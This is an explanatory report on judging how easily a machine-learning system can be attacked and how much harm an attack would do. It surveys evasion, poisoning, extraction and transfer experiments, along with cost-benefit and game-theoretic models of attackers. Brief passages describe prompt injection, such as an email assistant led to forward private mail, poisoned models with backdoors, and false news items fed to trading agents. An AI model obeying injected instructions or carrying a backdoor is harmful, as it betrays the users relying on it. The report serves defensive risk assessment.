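# Ease of Attack and Attack Damage: Two Questions to Answer Before Deploying a Machine-Learning System

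## Where the two questions come from and what they mean

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Social networks use it to filter posts, and carmakers use it to read road signs. Someone who wants such a system to fail can exploit the way it learned, for instance by sticking tape on a road sign so that a car misreads it, or by slipping bad examples into the data that the system learns from. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers in the field posted between 2021 and July 2024.

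An organisation deciding whether to deploy a machine-learning system has to ask about security as well as whether the system works. It needs to know how easily an adversary could attack the system, and how likely and how harmful an attack would be. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Comiter (2019) put both questions into a short pre-deployment test. Marcus Comiter was then a doctoral candidate in computer science at Harvard and a non-resident fellow of the Belfer Center, the research centre at Harvard Kennedy School that published his report.

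### The AI suitability test

Comiter proposed the "AI suitability test" as the opening step of a wider compliance programme, which he modelled on the security rules that companies follow when they handle card payments. Whoever is deciding on an AI system answers five questions:

- Value: what economic and social benefit will the system bring?
- Ease of attack: how easily could an adversary carry out an attack on it?
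- Damage: what harm would an attack do?
- Opportunity cost: what does the organisation, or society, lose by not building it?
- Alternatives: could something other than AI do the job?

He concedes that value is subjective and asks only that the organisation be able to justify its answer to an auditor. Ease of attack depends on the system's technical characteristics, above all on whether the training data is public or an outsider could assemble similar data. Damage covers both the likelihood of an attack and its consequences. He suggests gauging it through red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find out how it fails. On opportunity cost, he argues that the risk of attack does not cancel the system's benefits. Where a method without AI does a similar job at a similar cost, he says an organisation should not choose AI merely for the sake of progress. The lack of such a method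 strengthens the case for AI, even if an adversary could attack it.

The people responsible for the system, whether in a company, a public agency or the armed forces, answer the two questions. Comiter advises them to consult law enforcement, academics and think tanks on the individual answers and the final weighing. In his proposal, regulators support them by writing guidelines, or specific tests and metrics in fields that need closer oversight. When regulators assign blame after an attack, they should also consider whether the test was carried out in good faith. Systems already in use should go through the test too, and operators should update those that prove too vulnerable, in some cases taking them offline until they are updated.

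The test produces a level of AI use, ranging from full autonomy, through varying degrees of human oversight, to no AI at all. Comiter compares this range to the automation levels for self-driving cars. He favors the middle because a person who can check or overrule the system limits the effect of a successful attack. He also says that vulnerability alone does not rule out AI, and that the answers on damage and alternatives should weigh most.

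He does not say how to weigh the five answers. He gives no scale for any of them and no rule for combining them, and only suggests the US road-safety regulator's cost-analysis method as inspiration. Two assessors could give the same five answers and still recommend different levels of AI use.

### How a model learns, and how people attack it

The centre of a machine-learning system is the model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Lohn (2020) writes in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that a model can have anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions of parameters. To train a model that recognises stop signs, a developer collects hundreds or thousands of correctly labelled pictures of them. The training program then adjusts the parameters step by step until the model's outputs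 match the labels. The parameters now hold patterns, such as large areas of red and the shapes of four letters. After training, the developer builds the model into a larger system that turns the model's outputs into decisions and actions.

Comiter describes two weaknesses that follow from this. Many models have no source of knowledge besides their training data, so anyone who corrupts the data also corrupts the model. The patterns are also brittle, because they work on inputs that resemble the training data but can fail badly on variations it doesn't contain. Since the data is finite, an attacker can keep inventing such variations.

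Comiter sorted attacks into two kinds, those on inputs and those on training, but current usage divides them more finely. The definitions in the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, date from March 2025. NIST's website lists one error in the taxonomy, on the page that indexes the attack types, for a future revision. Four kinds of attack matter most to an organisation about to deploy a system.

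In an **evasion** attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building with towers and a stone front. A common image-recognition model labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, which was reasonable because the model has no label for universities. Without tampering with the model, Lohn then made a series of changes to the photograph that were too small for most people to notice, and the model labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence.

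In a **poisoning** attack, the attacker interferes while the model is still learning, by inserting or altering training examples or by corrupting the training process. Comiter's toy example is a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and reject Bob. If someone replaces some of Alice's training pictures with pictures of Bob, the lock will let Bob in. A poisoned model may also have a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance.

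**Extraction.** An attacker can send a model queries and use the answers to build a close copy of it or recover information about its training data. Lohn describes a company that offers medical diagnoses from a questionnaire. Models are often more confident about people whose records were in the training data than about similar people whose records were not, so an outsider who sees the confidence scores may work out that a given person was one of the patients. Vassilev and colleagues use "model extraction" only for attempts to learn a model's architecture or parameters, and they list attacks on training data separately. This report uses "extraction" for both because an attacker can do both through queries.

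**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in instructions and data through the same channel. An application adds outside text to its designer's instructions, and an attacker exploits this by putting their own instructions in that text. The attacker may be the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Researchers have shown that an incoming message could make an email assistant forward private mail to a stranger. Comiter and Lohn wrote before such products were common, and neither covers this attack.

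How much the attacker knows matters as much as the kind of attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system's internals and can at most send queries and read the answers. The NIST taxonomy groups the many cases in between as gray-box attacks, where the attacker might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box tests measure how well a system withstands the worst-case adversary.

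A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. One threat model for a social network's filter might describe a user who wants to keep a banned video online, has never seen the model and can upload as often as they like. Another might describe a contractor who labels the training data. The same filter could be hard for the user to evade but easy for the contractor to poison, so any judgment of how easy it is to attack needs to specify the attacker.

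### What makes an attack easy

Comiter classifies evasion attacks by what the attacker has. An attacker with the model itself can find the necessary alteration relatively easily, using textbook optimisation methods and free software. Models are often public, and a thief can copy the file of a private one. An attacker who has only the training data can train a copy of the model and design the attack on that. Attacks built this way often work on the original too, a property called transfer. Without the data, they can collect a similar dataset and do the same. If they have no such dataset but can see the model's outputs, as any customer of an online service can, they can use those outputs to guide the attack. Evasion is hardest when the attacker has none of these. Even then, they can upload variants to a content filter and check which stay up, and a variant that works once may work again.

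Lohn devotes a chapter to how easy attacks are, how widespread the weaknesses are and how well defences hold up, and he gives figures where Comiter does not. He and his colleagues made many versions of the Healy Hall attack in one afternoon. Each took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second on a free online computing service. He reports that a few hundred or a few thousand queries can be enough to work out how a model operates in an extraction attack, and that altering a single training example is sometimes enough for a poisoning attack. He argues from this that attacking a model often takes less expertise than designing one and fewer resources than training one.

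Lohn qualifies these figures. His one-second attack was white-box, meaning that he had an exact copy of the target model. The doctored photograph had a good chance of causing some mistake in an unfamiliar model, but forcing a particular mistake, such as "triceratops", would have been harder. Poisoning can take far longer than a second, because the attacker often has to train a model to confirm that the poison works. In any attack, the attacker also has to get it in front of the target and make sure that it has the intended effect there, and the effort this takes varies from case to case.

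Lohn says that every machine-learning model is open to some kind of attack, but the kind differs. An attacker trying to evade a model with few inputs has little to manipulate. Image recognition has fared badly against such attacks partly because every pixel of an image is an input. Models trained on few records are more vulnerable to extraction attacks, because each record leaves a large trace that the attack can find.

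Defences don't make attacks as hard as one would hope. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single person in the training data, but it usually makes the model less accurate. A company can slow extraction by capping the number of queries, though a cap is unattractive if the company charges by the query. In 2020, Lohn described a cycle in which researchers publish defences against evasion and poisoning and others soon defeat them. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still described most countermeasures as empirical, meaning that developers adopt them because they seem to work, without the kind of proof that supports modern cryptography.

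Comiter's example of an easy target is a military system that classifies an adversary's aircraft. Its training data would probably consist of radar signatures, the distinctive ways aircraft reflect radar. Even if the country building the classifier collects the signatures itself, encrypts them and detects every intruder, the adversary can record its own aircraft, build a similar dataset and use it to design an attack without access to the original data or model. If the people running the test judge the classifier easy to attack for this reason, Comiter writes, AI may not suit the job. An adversary that suspects someone is recording its aircraft can also poison the training data by altering the aircraft.

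The example is a good argument that secrecy is weak protection when the adversary controls what the model has to recognise. It does not show that the whole attack would be easy. The adversary's recordings would have to resemble the other side's closely enough for the attack to transfer, and the adversary would need an alteration that fits on a real aircraft and still works when measured by radar. Comiter notes that sensors can destroy fine detail, so attacks on physical objects may need coarser patterns. It takes field tests, such as RAND's, to determine how much this hinders an attacker. It is also odd that he bases his verdict on ease alone, without mentioning damage or alternatives, when he says elsewhere that ease should not decide the matter.

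### What an attack would cost

His other example, which applies more of the test, is a social network that uses a model to find and remove extremist content. The filter is valuable, but it is open to attack because uploads reach the model as digital files, with no camera in between to blur a subtle alteration. Comiter reasons that an attack can at worst make the filter ineffective, which leaves the network no worse off than without one. The alternatives are poor because people cannot review the volume of material posted. He cites more than three billion images shared online every day, and reports that Facebook removed 21 million pieces of lewd content in the first quarter of 2018, 96 percent of which its algorithms had flagged. AI therefore still suits the application, even though the filter may be weak. The network should nonetheless audit posts by hand from time to time, and increase human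 review when an audit shows that someone has beaten the filter.

The case for low damage depends heavily on the comparison with having no filter. A network that had employed fewer human moderators because it trusted its filter would be worse off after an attack than one that had never installed a filter. The attack might also go on for a long time, since, as Comiter points out in an earlier chapter, the content gets through without setting off an alarm. He also writes there that society is left defenceless if such filters fail, and later lists them among the high-risk private uses for which regulators should make compliance mandatory. Those statements are hard to reconcile with low damage. The comparison also covers only evasion. Someone who poisoned the filter so that it deleted lawful posts would create a problem that the network would not have had without a filter. Comiter's conclusion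 may well still hold, because it rests mostly on the lack of alternatives, but "no worse than no filter" understates the damage.

### Three quantities to keep apart

Comiter's notion of damage combines the likelihood of an attack with its consequences. NIST similarly defines risk by the extent to which an event threatens a system and the severity of the outcome if the event occurs. These definitions are good enough for a rough discussion, but an estimate needs more care because "the likelihood of an attack" can mean the chance that somebody tries or the chance that somebody tries and succeeds. It is better to use three quantities: the chance of an attempt, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss if it does.

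Two cases from Lohn show that systems with similar technical weaknesses can differ greatly in how likely they are to be attacked. Film recommendation systems are vulnerable like any other model, but he sees relatively little incentive to attack them and so rates the risk as low. National security systems have the same sort of weakness, but they face well-funded adversaries with strong reasons to attack them.

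The other case is the stop sign that opens Comiter's report, where $1.50 worth of tape makes a car's software see a green light. Comiter imagines attackers repeating this at a city's largest intersections until traffic collapses. Lohn agrees that a similar attack, using a sticker to make the sign read as a 45 mph limit, is easy. But it does harm only if the car then drives into a busy intersection. A car may also be able to use lasers that detect crossing traffic, the sight of other cars stopping around it, and a map indicating that intersections usually have stop signs. If its designers let it act on several of these, the risk can stay low even though one component is easy to fool.

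Evaluators therefore need to define a successful attack before they measure the success rate. An attack can fool the sign-reading model without making the car run the sign, so a high success rate against the model is weak evidence of how often the car will run the sign. The loss also depends on the whole system and its surroundings. For example, the same misread sign causes no harm on an empty road.

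Ease of attack mainly affects the chance that an attack succeeds, but it also affects the chance that someone attempts one, since more people can carry out an easy attack. An assessor who scores ease separately and also lets it raise the likelihood within "damage" risks counting it twice. None of the three quantities determines how much risk is acceptable. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level because it depends on the application, so the decision stays with the organisation that deploys the system.

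## Theory: what an attacker needs and when an attack is worthwhile

An assessor needs a way to measure ease of attack. The early theory focused on spam filters, because spammers were already rewriting their messages to get past the filters.

### The cheapest message that gets through

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) imagined an attacker facing a classifier, a model that here labels inputs "malicious" or "not malicious". The attacker doesn't know the classifier's parameters but can send it inputs and see the labels. The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. They also have a cost function, which measures how much worse each possible input serves them than their ideal one. A spammer's ideal input is the email with the best sales pitch, and every word they add, drop or disguise makes it sell a little less.

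The attacker wants the lowest-cost input that the classifier will pass. Lowd and Meek call that input's cost the minimal adversarial cost. They measure difficulty by how many queries the attacker needs to find that input, or one whose cost is within a fixed multiple of the minimum. A type of classifier counts as easy to attack if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features (roughly, as a square or cube) rather than doubling with each feature added.

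Take a made-up linear filter, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks any message that scores above 4. The weights are 4 for "prize", 4 for "free", 2 for "click", −3 for "meeting" and −2 for "regards". The spammer's ideal message contains "prize", "free" and "click", so it scores 10. One change can lower the score by at most 4, so the spammer needs at least two. Dropping "prize" and adding "meeting" brings the score to 3, so if every change costs 1, the minimal adversarial cost is 2. Now suppose the spammer needs "prize" and "free" to convey the offer, so dropping either one costs 5. The minimal adversarial cost rises to 3, because the lowest-cost message that passes keeps both words, drops "click" and adds "meeting" and "regards".

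A spammer who can't see a filter's weights has to find a message that passes by trial and error. Lowd and Meek proved that for linear filters that check only whether words are present, a polynomial number of queries is always enough to find one with at most twice the minimum number of word changes. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can get as close to the minimum total change as they like, even when some changes are weighted more heavily than others. The spammer can find a nearly optimal message without reconstructing the filter or even knowing whether a given word ever affects the verdict, which can be computationally intractable to work out. Some other classifiers are much harder to evade this way. If a classifier passes only two inputs and the attacker knows the one further from what they want to send, they can find the other only by luck or exhaustive search.

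Lowd and Meek also simulated the attack on two spam filters, which they trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median attack on the first filter took 261,000 queries and changed 23 words. With only the 1,000 most common words, it took 25,000 queries but changed 34 words. The second filter was easier to attack, and with the shorter list the median attack took 10,000 queries and changed 12 words. More than half the attacks changed at most 17 percent more words than the minimum needed, and none changed over 50 percent more. These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict, which were 16.3 percent of runs on the first filter and 27.6 percent on the second.

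A query count measures ease of attack only if we know how hard each query is to make. In the simulation, a query is an email to a test account, and sending 10,000 of those is little trouble for someone who sends spam by the million. Walking up to a face-recognition gate 10,000 times would be infeasible. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that it is an idealisation to assume the attacker can submit any input and knows its cost. They leave open how useful an attacker's knowledge remains after the operator retrains the filter.

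### The standard definition of an adversarial example

Once researchers discovered that barely visible changes could fool image-recognition models, most of them stopped measuring the attacker's costs and measured the size of the change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual definition. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

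Here x is the natural input, such as an unaltered photograph, and y is its correct label. The model is f, so f(x′) is the label it gives the altered input x′. D measures the distance between x and x′, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the attacker may use. A common choice for D is the largest change to any one pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.3, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.3. Another choice is to count the changed features, as the equal-cost spammer does.

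The definition assumes that a change smaller than ε never alters what the picture shows, so any change of label is a mistake. Researchers can then score a model by the share of test inputs it still labels correctly under the worst permitted change. Finding that change exactly is usually intractable, so they run the strongest attacks they can devise. A good score may therefore mean only that nobody has found the right attack yet. This is why Carlini and colleagues insist that testers design new attacks for each defence.

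Robustness in this sense differs from ease of attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study that broke seven published defences, notes that taking ten seconds to attack instead of one does not make a defence more robust. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) recommend that machine learning adopt an older principle from computer security, the work factor, under which the defender aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Nine extra seconds would deter nobody on either view. Nine extra months would also leave the robustness score unchanged, but they would make the attack much harder.

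### Why attacks transfer

The usual explanation of transfer is that models trained for the same task on similar data learn similar patterns, and so make similar mistakes. In the toy filter example, a second company trains its own filter on other people's mail from the same period and gets weights of 5 for "prize", 3 for "free", 2 for "click" and −4 for "meeting", again with a limit of 4. The spammer's two-change message, with "free", "click" and "meeting", scores 1 and gets through, although the spammer never queried this filter. In a third company's mail, "meeting" is as common in spam as in real messages, so its filter gives the word a weight of 0, scores the message 5 and blocks it.

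In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) list three ways an attacker's practice model can differ from the target: the source of the training data, the model's architecture, and the balance between classes, such as the proportion of spam to ordinary mail. In 13,000 tests on image classifiers, mismatches in all three weakened attacks. These results fit the explanation that attacks transfer because models learn similar patterns, but don't prove it. They also point out that real attackers don't know which mismatches they face. An attacker relying on transfer therefore has to guess the chance of success before deciding whether the attack is worth trying.

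### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that the limit ε describes hardly any real attacker. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. People who pirate a boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Spammers who send pictures compose them from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition lock anything.

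A well-known example is the stop sign. An attacker could make a subtle adversarial sign, but this takes effort and expertise and may fail against the car's actual model, whereas knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Self-driving cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks signs down.

A model can therefore do well on the small-change test and still be easy to attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for recognising handwritten digits, which nobody had broken with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they changed the background freely but kept the digit legible, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line at random across the image also worked, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model. An attacker can also submit ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences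 make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with that last point in the same paper. He argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. Small-change attacks do well on all three criteria.

The main reply to Gilmer and colleagues is that the small-change test is a minimum requirement. Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, accept that a system can pass the test without being robust under realistic conditions. But they argue that a system that fails it will almost certainly fail under those conditions too, because an attacker with more freedom can do whatever a restricted one can. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) adds that any reasonable definition of an imperceptible change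 would include very small changes to pixels.

The reply is sound where attackers supply the digital file, as they do with a content filter. It is weaker where the input comes through a camera or another sensor. Evtimov and colleagues, who examined deployed systems with millions of users, report that most relevant attackers can't make such tiny changes to a model's input. These attackers have more freedom than the definition allows in one respect and less in another, so a system that fails the test may still withstand them. In either setting, an assessor learns little from a pass, because it rules out only one narrow way of attacking.

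### When an attack pays

Someone who can attack a model still has to want to. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability p, brings the attacker a gain G if it does, and costs C whether it works or not. A rational attacker goes ahead only if

p × G − C > 0

and no other route to the same goal leaves them better off. C includes the queries, the equipment, the attacker's time and the risk of punishment.

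Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, built this reasoning into robustness testing for systems such as fraud detectors, whose inputs are records rather than images. They consider what a change costs the fraudster and how much money gets through, because it makes little sense to ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201 is imperceptible. Their attacker queries the model to check that an altered record passes, and uses the record only if the gain minus the cost exceeds a chosen margin. If disguising a payment costs $300, it is worth doing for a $2,000 payment but not for a $200 one. In their experiments, defences that gave all records equal importance could make a model less robust against profit-seeking attackers.

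The figures in this table are invented to show how the condition works.

| Target | Chance of success | Cost | Gain if it succeeds | Expected net gain | Best other route | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | 90% | $50 | $20 | −$32 | None | No attack |
| Large-payment fraud detector | 10% | $30,000 | $1,000,000 | $70,000 | None | Attack the model |
| Face check at an online bank | 60% | $500 | $5,000 | $2,500 | Stolen password, net gain $3,800 | Steal the password |

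The recommender is the easiest to fool, but nobody tries. The fraud detector defeats nine in ten attacks and still draws attackers. The bank's face check is weak and worth attacking, but a thief has better options. Similarly, Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone could alter a cheque so that a machine misreads the amount, but ordinary forgery works without fooling any model. Evtimov and colleagues also judged unsophisticated attacks more likely in practice than adversarial examples.

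The condition also shows how strong a defence must be to deter an attacker. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a study of cybersecurity in general, derives that attacks become unprofitable once the defender blocks more than a share 1 − C/G of them. For the fraud detector, that threshold is 97 percent. The film recommender needs no defence, because an attack costs more than it could bring in.

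Reuse can make such an attack worthwhile. If the trick that fools one film recommender also works on ten others like it at no extra cost, the expected gain over those ten rises to $180, while the cost stays at $50. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of language models that trade shares, describes a similar attack, in which an attacker posts one false news item for trading agents to read. The study puts the cost of generating the item at under one cent and the attacker's profit at about $10 for each agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the same feed, the attacker would make about $100,000. The profit is an estimate, since the researchers measured only the trades that the false item triggered in a simulation on past market data.

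### Estimating the chance of an attempt

Game theory treats the attacker's decision as a response to the defender's. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy, and the other sees it before choosing. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models the owner of an AI system, who spends money on finding flaws before attackers do and on repairing damage after an attack. The attacker then decides how much effort, if any, to put into searching for a flaw. The model gives the cheapest mix of spending that makes searching not worthwhile for the attacker. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten break-ins without making them less likely. In the terms used above, finding flaws lowers p and quick repair lowers G.

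Majumdar and Chavan also work out when testing can eliminate all attacks. Suppose that a system is open to N attacks, that each round of testing finds any given unblocked attack with probability at least q, and that fixes work and last. The chance that any attack remains after t rounds is then at most N(1 − q)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a q of 5 percent, 225 rounds bring this below 1 percent. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, for instance because a language model accepts longer and longer conversations, the owner eventually blocks each attack, but there may always be another. The assumption that fixes last is demanding, since further training can undo a model's earlier safety training.

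*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) uses a simpler game, which yields a probability of attack, to study poisoning of a model that many vehicles train together. The attacker chooses whether to attack, and the defender chooses whether to defend. The attacker's payoff is the chance of success minus the cost of attacking. The defender's is the reduction in that chance minus the cost of defending. Suppose that an attack succeeds 80 percent of the time without the defence and 20 percent with it, and that attacking costs 0.5 and defending 0.15 on the same scale. If the defender always defends, the attacker does better not to attack. But if nobody attacks, the defender does better not to defend, which makes attacking worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, with the attacker attacking 25 percent of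 the time (0.15 divided by the 0.6 reduction in the chance of success) and the defender defending half the time.

That 25 percent attack rate depends on the defender's costs, not the attacker's. If the cost of attacking rises to 0.6, the attacker still attacks 25 percent of the time, but the defender defends only a third of the time. The result assumes two players who know each other's payoffs and reason perfectly, so it isn't a reliable forecast for a real system.

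Adversarial risk analysis lets a defender estimate the probability of an attack without knowing the attacker's payoffs. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains that the defender can either set this probability directly from past experience and judgment or model the attacker's decision. To model the decision, the defender describes the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs as ranges of possible values. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and works out the attacker's best choice each time. The estimated probability is the share of draws in which the best choice is to attack. *Adversarial classification* (2018) applies the method to classifiers in general, and *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019) applies it to malware detectors.

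This estimate comes closest to what an assessor needs, but it is only as reliable as the ranges it uses. Suppose the defender thinks the attacker's gain could be anything up to $100,000, with all values equally likely, and that the attacker expects a 20 percent chance of success. If the attack costs $5,000, it pays whenever the gain exceeds $25,000, so the estimated chance of an attempt is 75 percent. If it costs $15,000, the estimate falls to 25 percent. A defender who isn't sure which cost is right can't tell whether an attack is likely.

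Attackers may also fail to choose what is best for them. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) compares two ways of planning the defence of a computer network. One assumes that the attacker always picks the best option, and the other assumes that the attacker is more likely to pick better options. The first plan scored −77.55 when the attacker broke ties as the defender had assumed, and as low as −78.87 when the attacker broke them to do the most harm. The second plan scored about −77.8 however the attacker broke ties. The gap is small, but it suggests that a defender can plan for some irrationality with little loss in score.

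Other models don't estimate the chance of an attempt. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) fixes in advance the probability that an input is an attack. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) starts after the attempt has begun and follows the exchange between a language model and someone trying to get around its safeguards.

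### Motives, frequencies and costs

An assessor cannot use any of these models to find out what attackers want. Profit is the easiest motive to put into a formula, but *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2024) treats even that as an optional assumption, for settings where attackers are after money. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that people had posted on Twitter after fooling "Not Hotdog", a joke app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, though nobody stood to earn anything from doing so. An assessor could assign a value to amusement, revenge or military advantage, but would have to rely on judgment to choose it.

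Even a correct account of one attacker's decision also leaves out how many such people there are and how often they get the opportunity to attack. The frequency of attacks affects which model to choose as well as the estimate of losses. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a hardened model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

An attacker's costs are easier to estimate. Kireev and colleagues note that a defender needs only a figure that these costs are unlikely to fall below, because a system that withstands an attacker with those costs will also withstand one whose costs are higher. Researchers can look for such a figure by carrying out attacks and recording the queries, time and money they use.

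## Laboratory experiments on how much knowledge, access and money an attack takes

Laboratory experiments can measure how much each advantage helps an attacker. Researchers attack the same model repeatedly, reduce one advantage a little each time, and measure how much worse the attack does. They have varied what the attacker knows about the model, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's, and how much detail the system gives in its replies. Poisoning needs a different experiment, in which researchers vary how much of the training data the attacker controls.

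### Knowledge of the model

RAND, an American policy research institute, ran a simple test of how well secrecy protects a machine-learning system. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures, each showing one of ten things, such as a car, a dog or a ship. The classifier labelled 73 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

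They then played an attacker who could alter every pixel of a picture's digital file. Their method calculates which way to change each pixel to push a model towards a mistake. An attacker without the target model applies the method to a practice model and relies on transfer. They assumed that an attacker guessed wrong about any information it lacked. Each of the five attackers produced 10,000 altered pictures that the target had not been trained on.

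| What the attacker has | Drop in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

Keeping the data, architecture and parameters all secret raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by 10 percentage points, but it was still wrong more than four times in five. An attacker who had the model pushed accuracy slightly below the 10 percent that random guessing among ten equally common labels would give. Compared with knowing neither the data nor the architecture, knowing one of them lowered accuracy by 2 or 3 points, and knowing both lowered it by 8. Having the parameters as well lowered it by just 2 more. Zhang and colleagues give no error ranges, and two training runs of the same network rarely produce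 identical models, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

Secrecy protected the target so little because the attacker could work from a practice model that made similar mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 made such a model unusually easy to train because its pictures are so alike. The attacker also seems to have guessed the right type of network and got only its size wrong. This holds whether the target had 64 hidden layers and the practice model 32, as the main text says, or the target was a simple three-layer network, as a note describes it.

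Alecci and colleagues tested larger differences in their "DUMB" study. They had tried to attack the models of large technology companies but didn't know what data or architecture to use for a practice model. So they built a testbed with three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing. They trained three well-known architectures on each set, at four levels of class balance, for a total of 72 models. Within each task, they used every model both as the attacker's practice model and as the target. The pairs covered all eight combinations of matching or different data sources, architectures and class balances.

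Architecture mattered far more here than in RAND's experiment. Attacks built on a practice model almost failed when its architecture differed from the target's. The strongest method, designed to transfer between models, also did better when the architectures matched. On the men-and-women task, it fooled the target nearly every time in four of the eight combinations. Crude edits that need no practice model, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square, were generally weak, but they beat the other attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed.

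In RAND's experiment, a wrong guess about architecture reduced the attack's effect by 3 to 6 points. The two studies probably differ because of how wrong the guess was, since Alecci and colleagues used three separate designs. The quality of the target may matter too. Their attacks transferred poorly to models that almost always distinguished bicycles from motorbikes, but well to models that were poor at distinguishing men from women. RAND's target got more than a quarter of ordinary pictures wrong, and publicly available CIFAR-10 models do much better. Zhang and colleagues chose a weak target because they had to train many models quickly. Their 55 points may therefore overstate what an ignorant attacker could do to a good classifier.

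However, an organisation can't rely on the attacker guessing badly. Alecci and colleagues point out that attacker and target may both choose the best-known dataset and architecture, which puts the attacker in the easiest position without any spying. A company that adapts a popular public model effectively makes its architecture public.

### Access to similar training data

RAND's attackers gained 2 to 5 points from having the target's training data. To check that this result was not peculiar to their experiment, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack that used neither the target's training data nor its architecture, but first heavily blurred the pictures used to train the practice model. The blurring simulated an attacker who records the same objects with a different sensor or at a different resolution. It weakened the attack, raising the target's accuracy from 18 to 20 percent.

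This supports Comiter's concern that an outsider who can assemble similar data hardly needs the original. But a blurred picture of a ship still shows the same kind of ship, centred in the same kind of frame. An army that photographs vehicles in another country, in different weather and from different angles, will collect data that differ in more than sharpness, and tests on CIFAR-10 can't show how much those differences would weaken an attack. The experiment also gave the attacker direct access to every pixel, so it can't show what happens when the attacker has to alter a real object. That proved much harder in the drone and radar tests that RAND ran for the same study. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the experiment on the models it uses.

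The DUMB study comes closer to a realistic difference in data by using data from two search engines. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained practice models to Google-trained targets with attacks in the other direction. On the men-and-women task, the attacks on Google-trained models did better. This shows that the choice of data matters, but not how much a mismatch weakens an attack, because the practice model and the target had different training data in both directions. The researchers also cleaned both datasets by hand in the same way, which removed one difference that a real attacker would face.

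Alecci and colleagues' result on class balance is more useful to an assessor. When one class made up only 20 percent of the target's training pictures, it was easy to make pictures from that class pass as the common one, and very hard to do the reverse. Pictures from the rare class also needed smaller alterations. In security work the malicious items are usually the rare ones, so a filter trained on a few hateful posts among many ordinary ones may be most easily fooled into passing hateful posts as ordinary, which is what attackers want. Alecci and colleagues describe their tasks as toy-like and warn that the findings may not extend to models with more than two classes. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) has since applied the same framework to detecting faked media, where attackers have more to gain.

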